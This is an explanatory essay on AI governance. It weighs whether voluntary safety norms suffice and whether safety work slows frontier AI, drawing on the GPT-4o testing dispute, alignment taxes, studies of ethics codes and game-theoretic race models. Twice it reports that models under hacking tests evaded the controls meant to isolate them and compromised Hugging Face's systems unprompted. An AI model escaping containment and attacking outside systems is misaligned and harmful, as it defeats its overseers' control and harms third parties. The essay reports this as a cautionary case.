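# Whether norms of responsibility are enough for ethical AI, and whether safety work slows its progress

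## The two questions, and what would answer them

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, promised the White House that it would rigorously test new AI models for dangerous abilities. The next spring, it set the launch of its model GPT-4o for May 13, the day before Google was due to present new AI features. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled* that safety staff had nine days to assess the model. The staff pleaded for more time but did not get it.

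That episode raises two questions. The first is whether unenforced norms of responsible development and use are enough to bring good outcomes. The second is whether safety work slows progress on the most advanced AI and, if it does, by how much and whether the safety is worth the delay.

People dispute the meaning of the case more than its facts. OpenAI denies that Google's schedule determined its own, and says its launch dates depend only on internal safety and readiness processes. The Washington Post reported in 2024, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that the tests took a single week. A member of OpenAI's testing team told the Post that a week was sufficient but called the timing "squeezed", and a spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners". The complaints come from people who spoke anonymously. It is hard to say whether OpenAI kept its promise, partly because nobody had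 agreed on how much testing the promise required.

### What a responsibility norm is

A responsibility norm states how people should build or use AI, but no court or regulator enforces it. It can be a list of principles, a professional code, a usage policy or a pledge. OpenAI's promise was a voluntary commitment, a narrower kind of norm in which a company makes a specific public promise but remains legally free to change or drop it. More than a dozen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which said these would stay in effect until similar regulation came into force.

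Norms of responsibility apply to different groups. Developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, train the models. Deployers are organizations that offer a model, often somebody else's, to the public. For example, a bank with a customer chatbot might promise to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. Users include students whose university expects an honest note on where AI helped with an essay. The burden of following a norm varies enormously across these cases. The student's note takes a sentence, while a developer who holds back a model for two months may lose customers to a rival. Whether norms are enough therefore probably has a different answer for the student than for the developer.

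### Four tests of whether a norm suffices

A norm is enough only if four conditions hold: it is specific enough that someone could tell a breach from compliance, the people it addresses adopt it, they then follow it, and following it prevents the harm. Any of these can fail while the other three hold, and each takes different evidence to check.

Anyone can check how definite a commitment is by reading it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a frontier safety framework, a document in which a company sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards it will require if it finds them. It rules out deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". A promise of rigorous testing is vague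 in the same way. In April 2025, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time allowed for safety tests from months to days. If a pledge specifies no duration, even a cut that large does not clearly breach it. The vagueness is understandable here, since nobody knows in advance how long it takes to test for an ability that no model has yet had.

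Adoption can mostly be measured by counting the companies that sign on, but a single holdout can matter more than a dozen of them. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused the US Defense Department on safety grounds. The department cut its use of Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, as Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its own models for use on classified networks. OpenAI professes many of the same safety worries as Anthropic, yet the department still got its models, and Anthropic lost a customer because of its restraint.

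Compliance is harder to see from outside. The public learned about the nine days because employees talked to reporters. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the Post that outsiders cannot be sure that companies follow their internal policies, or that those policies are supported by "credible methods". The second concern is separate from the first, because a company can run every test it promised and still learn little if the tests are poor.

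The GPT-4o case also bears on prevention. OpenAI rated the model a "medium" risk for persuasion, its ability to change people's minds. According to Kahn and colleagues' source, a researcher found after the launch that the risk might be "high", a level at which OpenAI had said it would not release a model. OpenAI says the later tests were flawed. On either account one of the two measurements was wrong, and a norm that relies on such measurements can't be more reliable than they are.

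A worse failure of the same kind came in 2026. OpenAI was testing models for hacking ability and had reduced their safeguards so that the tests would show everything they could do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI was following the norm of testing before release, and the harm happened during the test. Measuring how much harm a norm prevents would require comparing the world with and without it, and such comparisons hardly ever exist. Evidence about prevention is therefore the thinnest of the four.

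### What safety work can cost

Safety work covers testing a model, training it to behave as intended, securing it against theft and monitoring what it does. Pace is how fast the abilities of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, improve. Whether more safety work slows that pace depends on which resources it uses up.

Researchers call the extra cost of a safer system over a less safe one the safety tax, or alignment tax. LessWrong's entry *Alignment Tax* describes a range from no tax, where a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one and there is no reason to build the unsafe one, to the maximum tax, where making the system safe makes it useless. Everybody expects the real tax to fall somewhere between the two, but that leaves a wide range.

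Jan Leike offered a more useful division in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He later co-led an OpenAI team on the risks of far more advanced AI. He resigned days after the GPT-4o launch, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

A *performance tax* is a loss of ability. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 accounting questions correctly, and after safety training it answers 76, because it now declines a few innocent questions about offshore companies. Leike proposes to express such a loss as the extra computing needed to win it back. If the safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing, a tax of 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike's post gives 40% for that case, counting all four attempts and not just the three extra ones.)

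A *development tax* is the effort and money spent on safety work. Suppose the same firm pays forty people for six months to write and grade test questions, and the finished model is as good as before and ships on the same day. The firm has spent more money, but its customers notice no difference. Leike roughly guessed that the development tax for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on.

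A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay that safety work adds before a model's release. If a model is ready on March 1 but safety training and tests last until April 12, customers buy elsewhere for six weeks. This tax can fall with practice. Leike reports that turning GPT-3 into a well-behaved model took about nine months, and that OpenAI could later do similar work in three by reusing data and code. But he warns against extrapolating, because methods that work on today's models will stop working once models do things that people struggle to judge.

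The taxes affect the pace of progress in different ways. A lower score makes a product worse but doesn't necessarily slow research. Development effort spent on safety slows the frontier only if the same people and computers would otherwise have been making models more capable, which is quite likely at a company short of both. A tax can also be negative. Researchers have measured performance taxes since 2021, and on some tests safety training raised the scores.

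### Why a late release need not mean slower progress

GPT-4o was already trained when the safety teams asked for more days to test it. Another month of tests would have delayed the launch, but OpenAI's researchers could have spent that month on the next model.

The distinction has since become more important. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates three stages in a model's life: research, deployment inside the company and deployment outside it. Delaying the last stage doesn't stop the other two, so a model that is never released can still help build its successor. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that it had no plans to offer to the public. Staff were using it heavily for coding and for generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and the company was not slowing development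 broadly. That May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

By November, unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were far more powerful than the public ones, according to more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Some employees wanted to keep future models in-house. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is also a reason not to judge safety by release dates.

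A late release can slow progress indirectly, because sales pay for computing and users find faults that testers miss. It could also speed progress up, if computers that would have served customers go to research instead. Stopping training slows progress more directly, as when OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

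So answering the question about speed requires a measure of pace that does not depend on launch dates. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Formally, perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*, where *L* is the average of −ln *p* and *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Companies could compare this number during training, long before a launch, provided they used the same text. But perplexity in the first phase of training would miss gains from reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error from rewards. Mills names reinforcement learning as one of the techniques behind the recent rapid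 gains.

### How the answers combine

The two questions depend on each other because people follow a norm more readily when they lose little by doing so. Leike argued that companies in a highly competitive market cannot bear significant safety taxes unless someone enforces the same standards on all of them. He thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can switch easily. His example was DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he noted that the products differed in other ways too. Since 2013, theorists have modeled how such competition might push rivals to cut back on safety.

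Companies acknowledge the problem in their own rules. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. These are real limits, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, described every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

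Each pair of answers points to a different policy.

| | Safety work barely slows the frontier | Safety work slows the frontier a good deal |
|---|---|---|
| **Unenforced norms suffice** | Spread good practice and publish methods. A law would add cost and little safety. | Companies accept delay of their own accord. Governments can help them agree on a pace, and should ask whether the delay is worth what the public loses by it. |
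| **Unenforced norms do not suffice** | Legislate. Compulsory tests and inspections cost little speed, so the case against them is weak. | Decide first whether the delay is worth it. If it is, a rule has to bind all serious rivals, foreign ones included, or the careful ones lose ground. |

Norms could be enough even if they slowed progress a lot, but they would be fragile, since each company that kept them could gain by being the first to stop. Companies might also skip safety work that would slow them only a little. Leike points out that even a firm without competitors loses sales with each day of delay, and the people harmed by a bad model are often not the ones who would pay to make it safer.

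The answers can also change. The EA Forum's entry on the alignment tax credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two approaches: getting developers to accept the tax, through persuasion or coordination, and doing research that reduces it. If that research succeeded, the hard choices on the right of the table would be unnecessary. The leading companies have also disagreed about where they stand. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that, within a few days in August 2026, Anthropic said its most capable models would need no pause if the safeguards in its risk report were followed, while OpenAI slowed down because it feared that abilities were advancing faster than safety.

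Five positions recur in these debates. The first is that norms are enough, because a careful company that still makes money will gain a good reputation and push its rivals to match it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this hope a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he no longer thinks it is sufficient. In June 2026 he joined those who hold the second position, that norms need law, and called for binding regulation, arguing that transparency alone was not enough. The third is that safety and progress help each other, because customers want a model that reliably does what they ask. One post in LessWrong's collection is titled *The case for a negative alignment tax*. The fourth is that safety slows progress but is worth it. Amodei's September essay takes this view, arguing that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical abilities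 could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The fifth is that slowing down is itself dangerous, because it postpones cures and may leave the technology to authoritarian governments. Amodei, whose father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, takes this concern seriously too.

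## Ethical principles, 2016 to 2020, and the case against relying on them

The earliest responsibility norms for AI were mostly lists of principles. Companies and governments declared that AI should be fair, transparent and safe, but usually didn't say who would check. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 such documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. Google was one of those companies, and it later changed its principles. Twenty of the documents came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom. No African or South American country had issued one of its own.

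The lists looked alike. Five principles each appeared in more than half of the 84: transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and non-maleficence (the duty to do no harm) in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Sustainability appeared in only 14 and solidarity in only six. No principle appeared in all of them, but the overlap was arguably the beginning of a consensus.

The issuers agreed on the words, but Jobin and colleagues found that they disagreed about what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. To promote transparency, some wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted them to disclose a system's limitations or who had invested in it. Data protection offices and nonprofits mainly proposed audits, and companies mostly suggested technical solutions. The documents rarely defined responsibility, and they variously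 assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or a whole industry, so it was unclear whom to hold accountable when a principle was neglected.

### How one principle permits two opposite designs

Suppose a bank has promised to lend fairly and uses a model to rate loan applicants as good or poor risks. Two groups of 200 people apply. In both groups, 90% of the applicants rated good and 30% of those rated poor would repay. In the first group the model rates 150 people good and 50 poor, so 150 of the 200 would repay (135 plus 15). In the second it rates 100 good and 100 poor, so 120 would repay (90 plus 30).

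The bank could lend only to applicants rated good. Applicants with the same rating would then get the same answer whatever their group, which is what many people mean by fairness. But the bank would refuse 10% of the reliable borrowers in the first group (15 of 150) and 25% of those in the second (30 of 120).

The bank could instead give reliable borrowers the same chance of a loan in either group. To do this, it also lends to 60 of the 100 people in the second group with a poor rating, chosen at random. Eighteen of them repay, so the bank now refuses 12 of the 120 reliable borrowers, or 10%, the same share as in the first group. This is also what many people mean by fairness. However, 42 of the extra loans are not repaid, and a person in the first group with the same poor rating is refused a loan.

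The bank can't avoid the choice by correcting bias in the rating, because the rating already means the same thing in both groups. If the groups repay at different rates and some people rated poor would have repaid, a bank that lends only to people rated good will turn away a larger share of reliable borrowers in one group than in the other. Jobin and colleagues counted consistency, equality and non-discrimination under the single heading of justice and fairness. The bank could therefore adopt either design, or switch from one to the other, and still follow the principle that 68 documents share.

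Principles can also conflict. Jobin and colleagues give the example of collecting ever larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, which is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their own data.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

The best-known argument against relying on principles appears in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), by Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute. He observed that lists of AI principles had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The medical principles have shaped how medical schools teach and how committees review research. Mittelstadt argued that AI's principles would probably have less influence, because medicine supports its principles with four things that AI development lacks.

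One difference is that medicine has a common aim. Doctors disagree about what health is, but they all work for the patient's, and they owe the patient a fiduciary duty to put that person's interests first. A developer who builds a tool for criminal sentencing has no patient, and the interests of the company, the court that buys the tool and the defendant may all differ. The developer's main duty is to shareholders. Mittelstadt acknowledges that hospitals have budgets and drug companies seek profits, but answers that strict regulation keeps them from sacrificing patients to those ends. That seems right, but if regulation is what makes hospitals put patients first, then much of this difference is in legal accountability rather than shared purpose.

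AI developers may have moved a little closer to a common aim since then. The employees of competing companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* evidently share a worry about the speed of AI development, but that worry does not give a defendant or a customer any claim on them.

Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. Later versions gave patients' choices more weight, and the profession often learned from its worst failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people. In the United States, the National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such shared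 history. They may never learn how their choices affected people, and a system's failure is hard to trace to one member of a large team.

This history supports Mittelstadt's argument less well than he suggests. The doctors at Tuskegee belonged to a licensed profession with an ancient oath, but neither the license nor the oath stopped them. Reform came after the abuses became public, and partly through legislation. AI has begun to have failures of its own, such as when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. But no professional body covers the whole field, so it's unclear who could respond to such failures by setting duties for everyone in it.

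He next compares how doctors and AI developers apply principles. At the bedside, doctors usually follow hospital policies and precedents, which ethics committees and professional boards have worked out case by case, and seldom reason directly from "do no harm". An AI developer has to turn "be fair" into a general rule and then into a technical requirement, as in the bank's case, and agreement on the principle doesn't justify either step. Methods for building values into technology did exist in 2019, but researchers had tried them mostly in universities. Consulting the people affected and putting an ethicist on the team also cost money, which is a form of safety tax.

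This is where AI work has changed most. Frontier safety frameworks translate "avoid harm" into particular tests and safeguards, although some of the wording is still vague, such as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized". Ordinary programmers have begun to do something similar in the configuration files they write to instruct AI coding agents how to work on a project. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026) examined 40,079 such files from 8,893 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found statements related to ethics in 39.4% of them, mostly about accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability. These files mainly concern developers and maintainers, rather than the society and end users that public frameworks aim to protect. Counting the statements also doesn't show whether the agents obey them.

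Finally, medicine has legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued and can lose the license to practice. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional bodies in computing, can expel a member, but that person can keep working as before. Mittelstadt thought stronger mechanisms unlikely in the near term. He proposed licensing developers of high-risk systems first, such as police facial recognition, and wanted ethics to address companies and their business models as well as individual engineers.

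Lawmakers have since done more to regulate companies than to license developers. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on organizations that build or deploy certain systems, but it does not make AI development a licensed profession. Licensed professions such as law have written rules for using AI, but these rules bind their members, not the companies that trained the models.

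Mittelstadt's comparison can't show whether medicine's good conduct comes from licensing and liability. Medicine has all four advantages at once, and a doctor may treat patients well out of training, habit, sympathy or fear of a lawsuit. His reasoning does rely heavily on law, since he concludes that translating principles will stay a competitive process without "a fundamental shift in regulation". To find out what a code can do on its own, researchers have to give it to some people and withhold it from others.

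### What happens when people read a code

The ACM intends its code of ethics to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affects the decisions people make. The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 US developers with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

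Everyone then answered 11 vignettes, which the researchers had adapted from programmers' questions on an online forum, an earlier study and the news. Each offered two actions and the option "unsure". In one, participants chose whether to copy the company's data to a personal drive to keep working at home. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions inspections and cut pollution only during them.

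The code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or for professionals. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code were willing to write software that evades a test, as were 21 of the 56 who did not.

This experiment is too small to prove that codes don't work, though people often cite it as proof. With about fifty professionals in each group, chance can easily produce a gap of 15 percentage points or more, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. On a question about collecting user data, 8 of 29 students with the code chose the first option, against 15 of 34 without it, and even that gap was not statistically significant. Some vignettes left little room for improvement. In one, 59 of the 63 students declined to take the data home. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment tests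 only whether a code does more than a general appeal to ethics. McNamara and colleagues also measured only what people said they would do, and those given the code had read it just once.

One incidental finding is more encouraging. None of the 19 students who recognized the Volkswagen story would write the test-evading software, while 12 of the other 44 would. Students may learn more from a vivid case than from a rule. But the researchers did not choose which students knew the story, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways.

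The Volkswagen case also suggests that liability, even with heavy penalties, does little to deter a company that expects to escape detection. Emissions limits were law, and violating them eventually cost the company at least $30 billion. Engineers objected to managers but did not go to the authorities.

A later trial supports the first. In *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) presented the 2018 ACM code in multimedia form to some of 225 IT students and professionals, and found no measurable change in their answers. They describe the exposure as passive and suggest testing more active kinds. There is a hint that those might do better. In *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, Vakkuri and Kemell (2019) studied developers who used a step-by-step method from business ethics. The developers showed more responsibility, even though they had no motivation of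 their own to use the method.

Research on business codes is older and larger, but its findings are mixed. Mittelstadt draws on *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, a 2010 meta-analysis by Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues of more than thirty years of research on unethical choices at work. He takes the evidence to show that having a code has no discernible effect by itself, and that codes help only when an organization builds them into its culture and enforces them. *Effective, but not all the time*, an experiment on how to design codes, describes the same meta-analysis as finding a negative relationship between having a code and behaving ethically. A company may write a code because it has just had a scandal, so this relationship need not mean that codes do harm.

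*The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a dissertation that also pooled earlier studies, was more positive, finding that codes helped, as did enforcement and support from senior managers. Enforcement is the common element, although according to *Good apples in good barrels*, the evidence for it comes from a limited number of studies.

Unenforced promises can still change behavior. In *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), 21,506 people in the UK and the US earned money in a simple task, reported their own earnings and paid a 35% tax on what they reported. Some first took one of 21 honesty oaths. Those who took none reported 82.3% of their income on average. The most effective oath, a promise to be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task", raised that to 89.7% and cut the lost tax from 21.9% to 11.6%. A general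 promise to give honest information raised reported income to only 85.0%, and swearing it upon one's honor did no better, at 84.5%. Ten of the 21 oaths had a statistically significant effect.

The lesson for AI principles is that naming the exact behavior matters more than solemn language, which most of the 84 documents had. But it would be rash to apply the result to companies, because the participants risked small sums, acted alone and had no rival who gained by breaking the same oath.

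### Ethics washing, and what guidelines are good for

Some critics think companies like ethical principles because the principles are weak. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) concludes that guidelines most often do not affect decisions in AI. He compared 21 major guidelines and found that the only penalties for breaking them were loss of reputation or of membership in a professional body, which he considers weak. He also thinks companies benefit from publishing guidelines because this suggests to legislators that an industry can govern itself. The most common principles were those for which engineers already had technical fixes, yet only two of the 21 documents contained any technical explanation.

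Critics call this ethics washing, by analogy with greenwashing. A company displays its ethics to look responsible and avoid regulation. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, makes the broadest version of the charge. He calls AI principles meaningless, because words like "sustainability" can cover almost anything, including the oil industry's use of AI. He also calls them isolated, because they enter an industry and a university curriculum that mostly ignore ethics, and toothless, citing the outside council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI work, which would have had no power to stop a project. He recounts interviews at five companies developing AI, where everyone agreed ethics was important but nobody said their development work took it into account.

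The interviews are good evidence of a gap between principles and practice, at least in five companies. The claim about regulation is harder to establish. Governments wrote almost as many of the 84 documents as companies did, and governments don't need to avoid their own laws. In Europe, binding law also followed the principles. The European Commission's expert group published ethics guidelines in 2019, and the preamble to the AI Act cites them. Hagendorff could reply that the law would have come sooner without five years of talk about ethics, but there is no way to check. Still, the guidelines gave legislators terms and distinctions they could use, which is one of the better arguments for writing them.

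Munn also claims that principles are a dangerous distraction because they draw money and people away from more effective work. How much they divert depends on the document. By Hagendorff's count, Microsoft's principles were 75 words long, so they cannot have diverted much. The guideline from the IEEE, an engineers' association, was more than 108,000 words long, but the IEEE later developed technical standards from that project. Munn proposes auditing as one alternative, but an auditor needs some statement of what a system should do before judging whether the system complies.

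Vague guidelines can also be useful. A hospital may reasonably accept a less explainable model if it is more accurate, while a police force should probably not, so one precise rule could not suit both. A good guideline can leave the choice to the developer but require the developer to publish it. If the bank in the earlier example had to state which kind of fairness it had chosen, applicants could dispute the choice and an inspector could check the loans against it. This requirement would be a far more definite norm than "lending should be fair", and it could gain some legal force without a new licensing system. Makers of many products sold in the European Union already certify for themselves that their goods meet legal standards, and they are liable if the declaration is false.

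Another defense of written codes is that employees can point to them when refusing to do something unethical, which McNamara and colleagues list among the known benefits of codes. Mittelstadt sees some hope in the protests at Google, where staff objected to a Pentagon contract and the company did not renew it. The evidence that codes encourage people to speak up is weaker. *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context*, a study of 613 US management accountants, found that people in organizations with a corporate code perceived less wrongdoing but were no more inclined to report the wrongdoing they did see. Reporting wrongdoing can end an employee's career, and a code that nobody enforces does not protect them.

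## Why rivals might cut safety to win: models of a race since 2013

Unlike the people who swore honesty oaths, an AI company usually has rivals that could gain by breaking a promise it keeps. Since 2013, researchers have used mathematical models to study when a company that would rather be careful will cut safety for fear of losing to a less careful rival. These models can show when competition becomes a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because others might, and what would have to change for an unenforced norm to hold. Their numbers are mostly invented, so they can't be used to measure how dangerous AI is.

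### The 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

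A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the team's "enmity" toward that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

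Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *D*, which is also the rival's expected payoff from overtaking. If the rival stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It does better by overtaking when *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of *D*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without tempting the rival to undercut it, which is the paper's result.

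If *D* is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is only 0.5, with the same technology and the same lead, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The rival could still win by choosing a safety level just under 0.3, but its expected payoff would then be about 0.3, no more than it gets by losing (0.6 × 0.5). If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

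Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends this kind of model to include an agreement to share the winner's profits, which would leave the losers better off. In *The IAEA Solution*, a model of competition between countries, the leader shares some discoveries with a laggard, which agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology.

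### More teams and more information

The 2013 model also gives the chance of disaster for different numbers of teams and different states of knowledge. If capabilities can lie anywhere from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1, the formulas give these figures:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
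| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more competitors make the race more dangerous, as one might expect. More surprisingly, the race is also more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it ahead, while a team without this knowledge can't tell whether the cut would change the result.

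Neither finding always holds. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models an activity that threatens everybody once it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more reduces recklessness. But the most reckless competitor alone determines which levels of activity can last, so a norm could fail even if nearly everyone follows it.

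Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, revised the finding about competitors' knowledge of each other's capability. Competitors who gain this knowledge may discover that they are far apart and feel less pressure, or that they are nearly level and cut safety drastically. They found that public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge, except in highly decisive races, where a small lead makes victory very likely. The race in the 2013 model is fully decisive, because the highest score always wins. The real race is probably less decisive, because customers can use several AI models at once.

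### What would make cooperation stable

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then affiliated with OpenAI, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) when competing companies would keep each other careful. Their analysis starts from a game in which each of two companies either develops AI responsibly or cuts corners.

Suppose two companies each earn 3 if both are careful and 1 if both cut corners on safety. If only one cuts corners, it earns 4 and the careful one earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Cutting corners pays better whatever the other company does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both do it and each earns 1 instead of 3. A pledge to be careful changes none of these payoffs, so neither company has a reason to keep it.

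Now suppose customers avoid a careless company when a careful one is available, which lowers a lone corner-cutter's earnings by 2 points. It then earns 2, but would earn 3 by being careful too. Cutting corners is still the best response to a rival that does so. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, one where both companies are careful and one where both cut corners. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from being careful and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from cutting corners, so it should be careful if *p* is more than one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company earns more by cutting corners whatever the value of *p*.

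An unenforced norm can do real work in a coordination problem, because a company that expects its rivals to follow the norm has good reason to follow it too. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely:

- more trust that the other side will cooperate
- larger gains when everyone is careful
- a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone
- a smaller gain for a company that cuts corners alone
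- a larger loss when everyone cuts corners

Suppose a company in the stag hunt above earned 0.5 instead of nothing for being careful alone. Being careful would then be worthwhile with only a one-in-three chance that its rival would be careful too.

Repetition can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. Suppose the companies play the original game repeatedly and never again trust a company that cheats. A cheater gains 1 point now but loses 2 in every later round, so staying careful is worthwhile as long as each round has at least a one-in-three chance of leading to another. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round. Companies also have to be able to recognize cheating, which is hard when a promise is as vague as "rigorous testing".

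Drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market early, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers have raised the "bottom" to an acceptable level. Industries can also regulate themselves, with mixed results. The US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, perhaps because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor its program and impose penalties.

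### Racing for a prize with negative value

Companies may race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

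Firms in the model can expect to benefit from reaching AGI if the market is below a critical size. Above that size they can expect to lose, but they race anyway. In a simplified example with invented numbers, AGI is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. Two equally matched firms each expect to gain 5 (half of 70, minus 30), while five each expect to lose 16 (a fifth of 70, minus 30). But a firm that quits expects to lose 30, because the other four keep racing. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it races, so it may as well try to win.

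Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes more starkly that competitors will race however large the catastrophe would be. In the example above, a firm does 14 points better by staying in the race, even if it loses 1,000 points in a catastrophe instead of 100, because the risk of that loss is the same whether it stays or quits. This holds only if the firm's own decision has no effect on the risk. If quitting lowered the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 28%, it would save the firm an average of 2 points with a loss of 100, and 20 points with a loss of 1,000. In the second case the firm should quit, because 20 is more than the 14 points it gains by racing. A company's decision therefore depends largely on whether its leaders think the outcome would be about the same without them.

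Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider four policies: merging firms, regulating their resources, helping them make binding commitments, and starting a cautious public project. Each helps only in some circumstances. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and below the critical market size it also makes AGI safer. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms.

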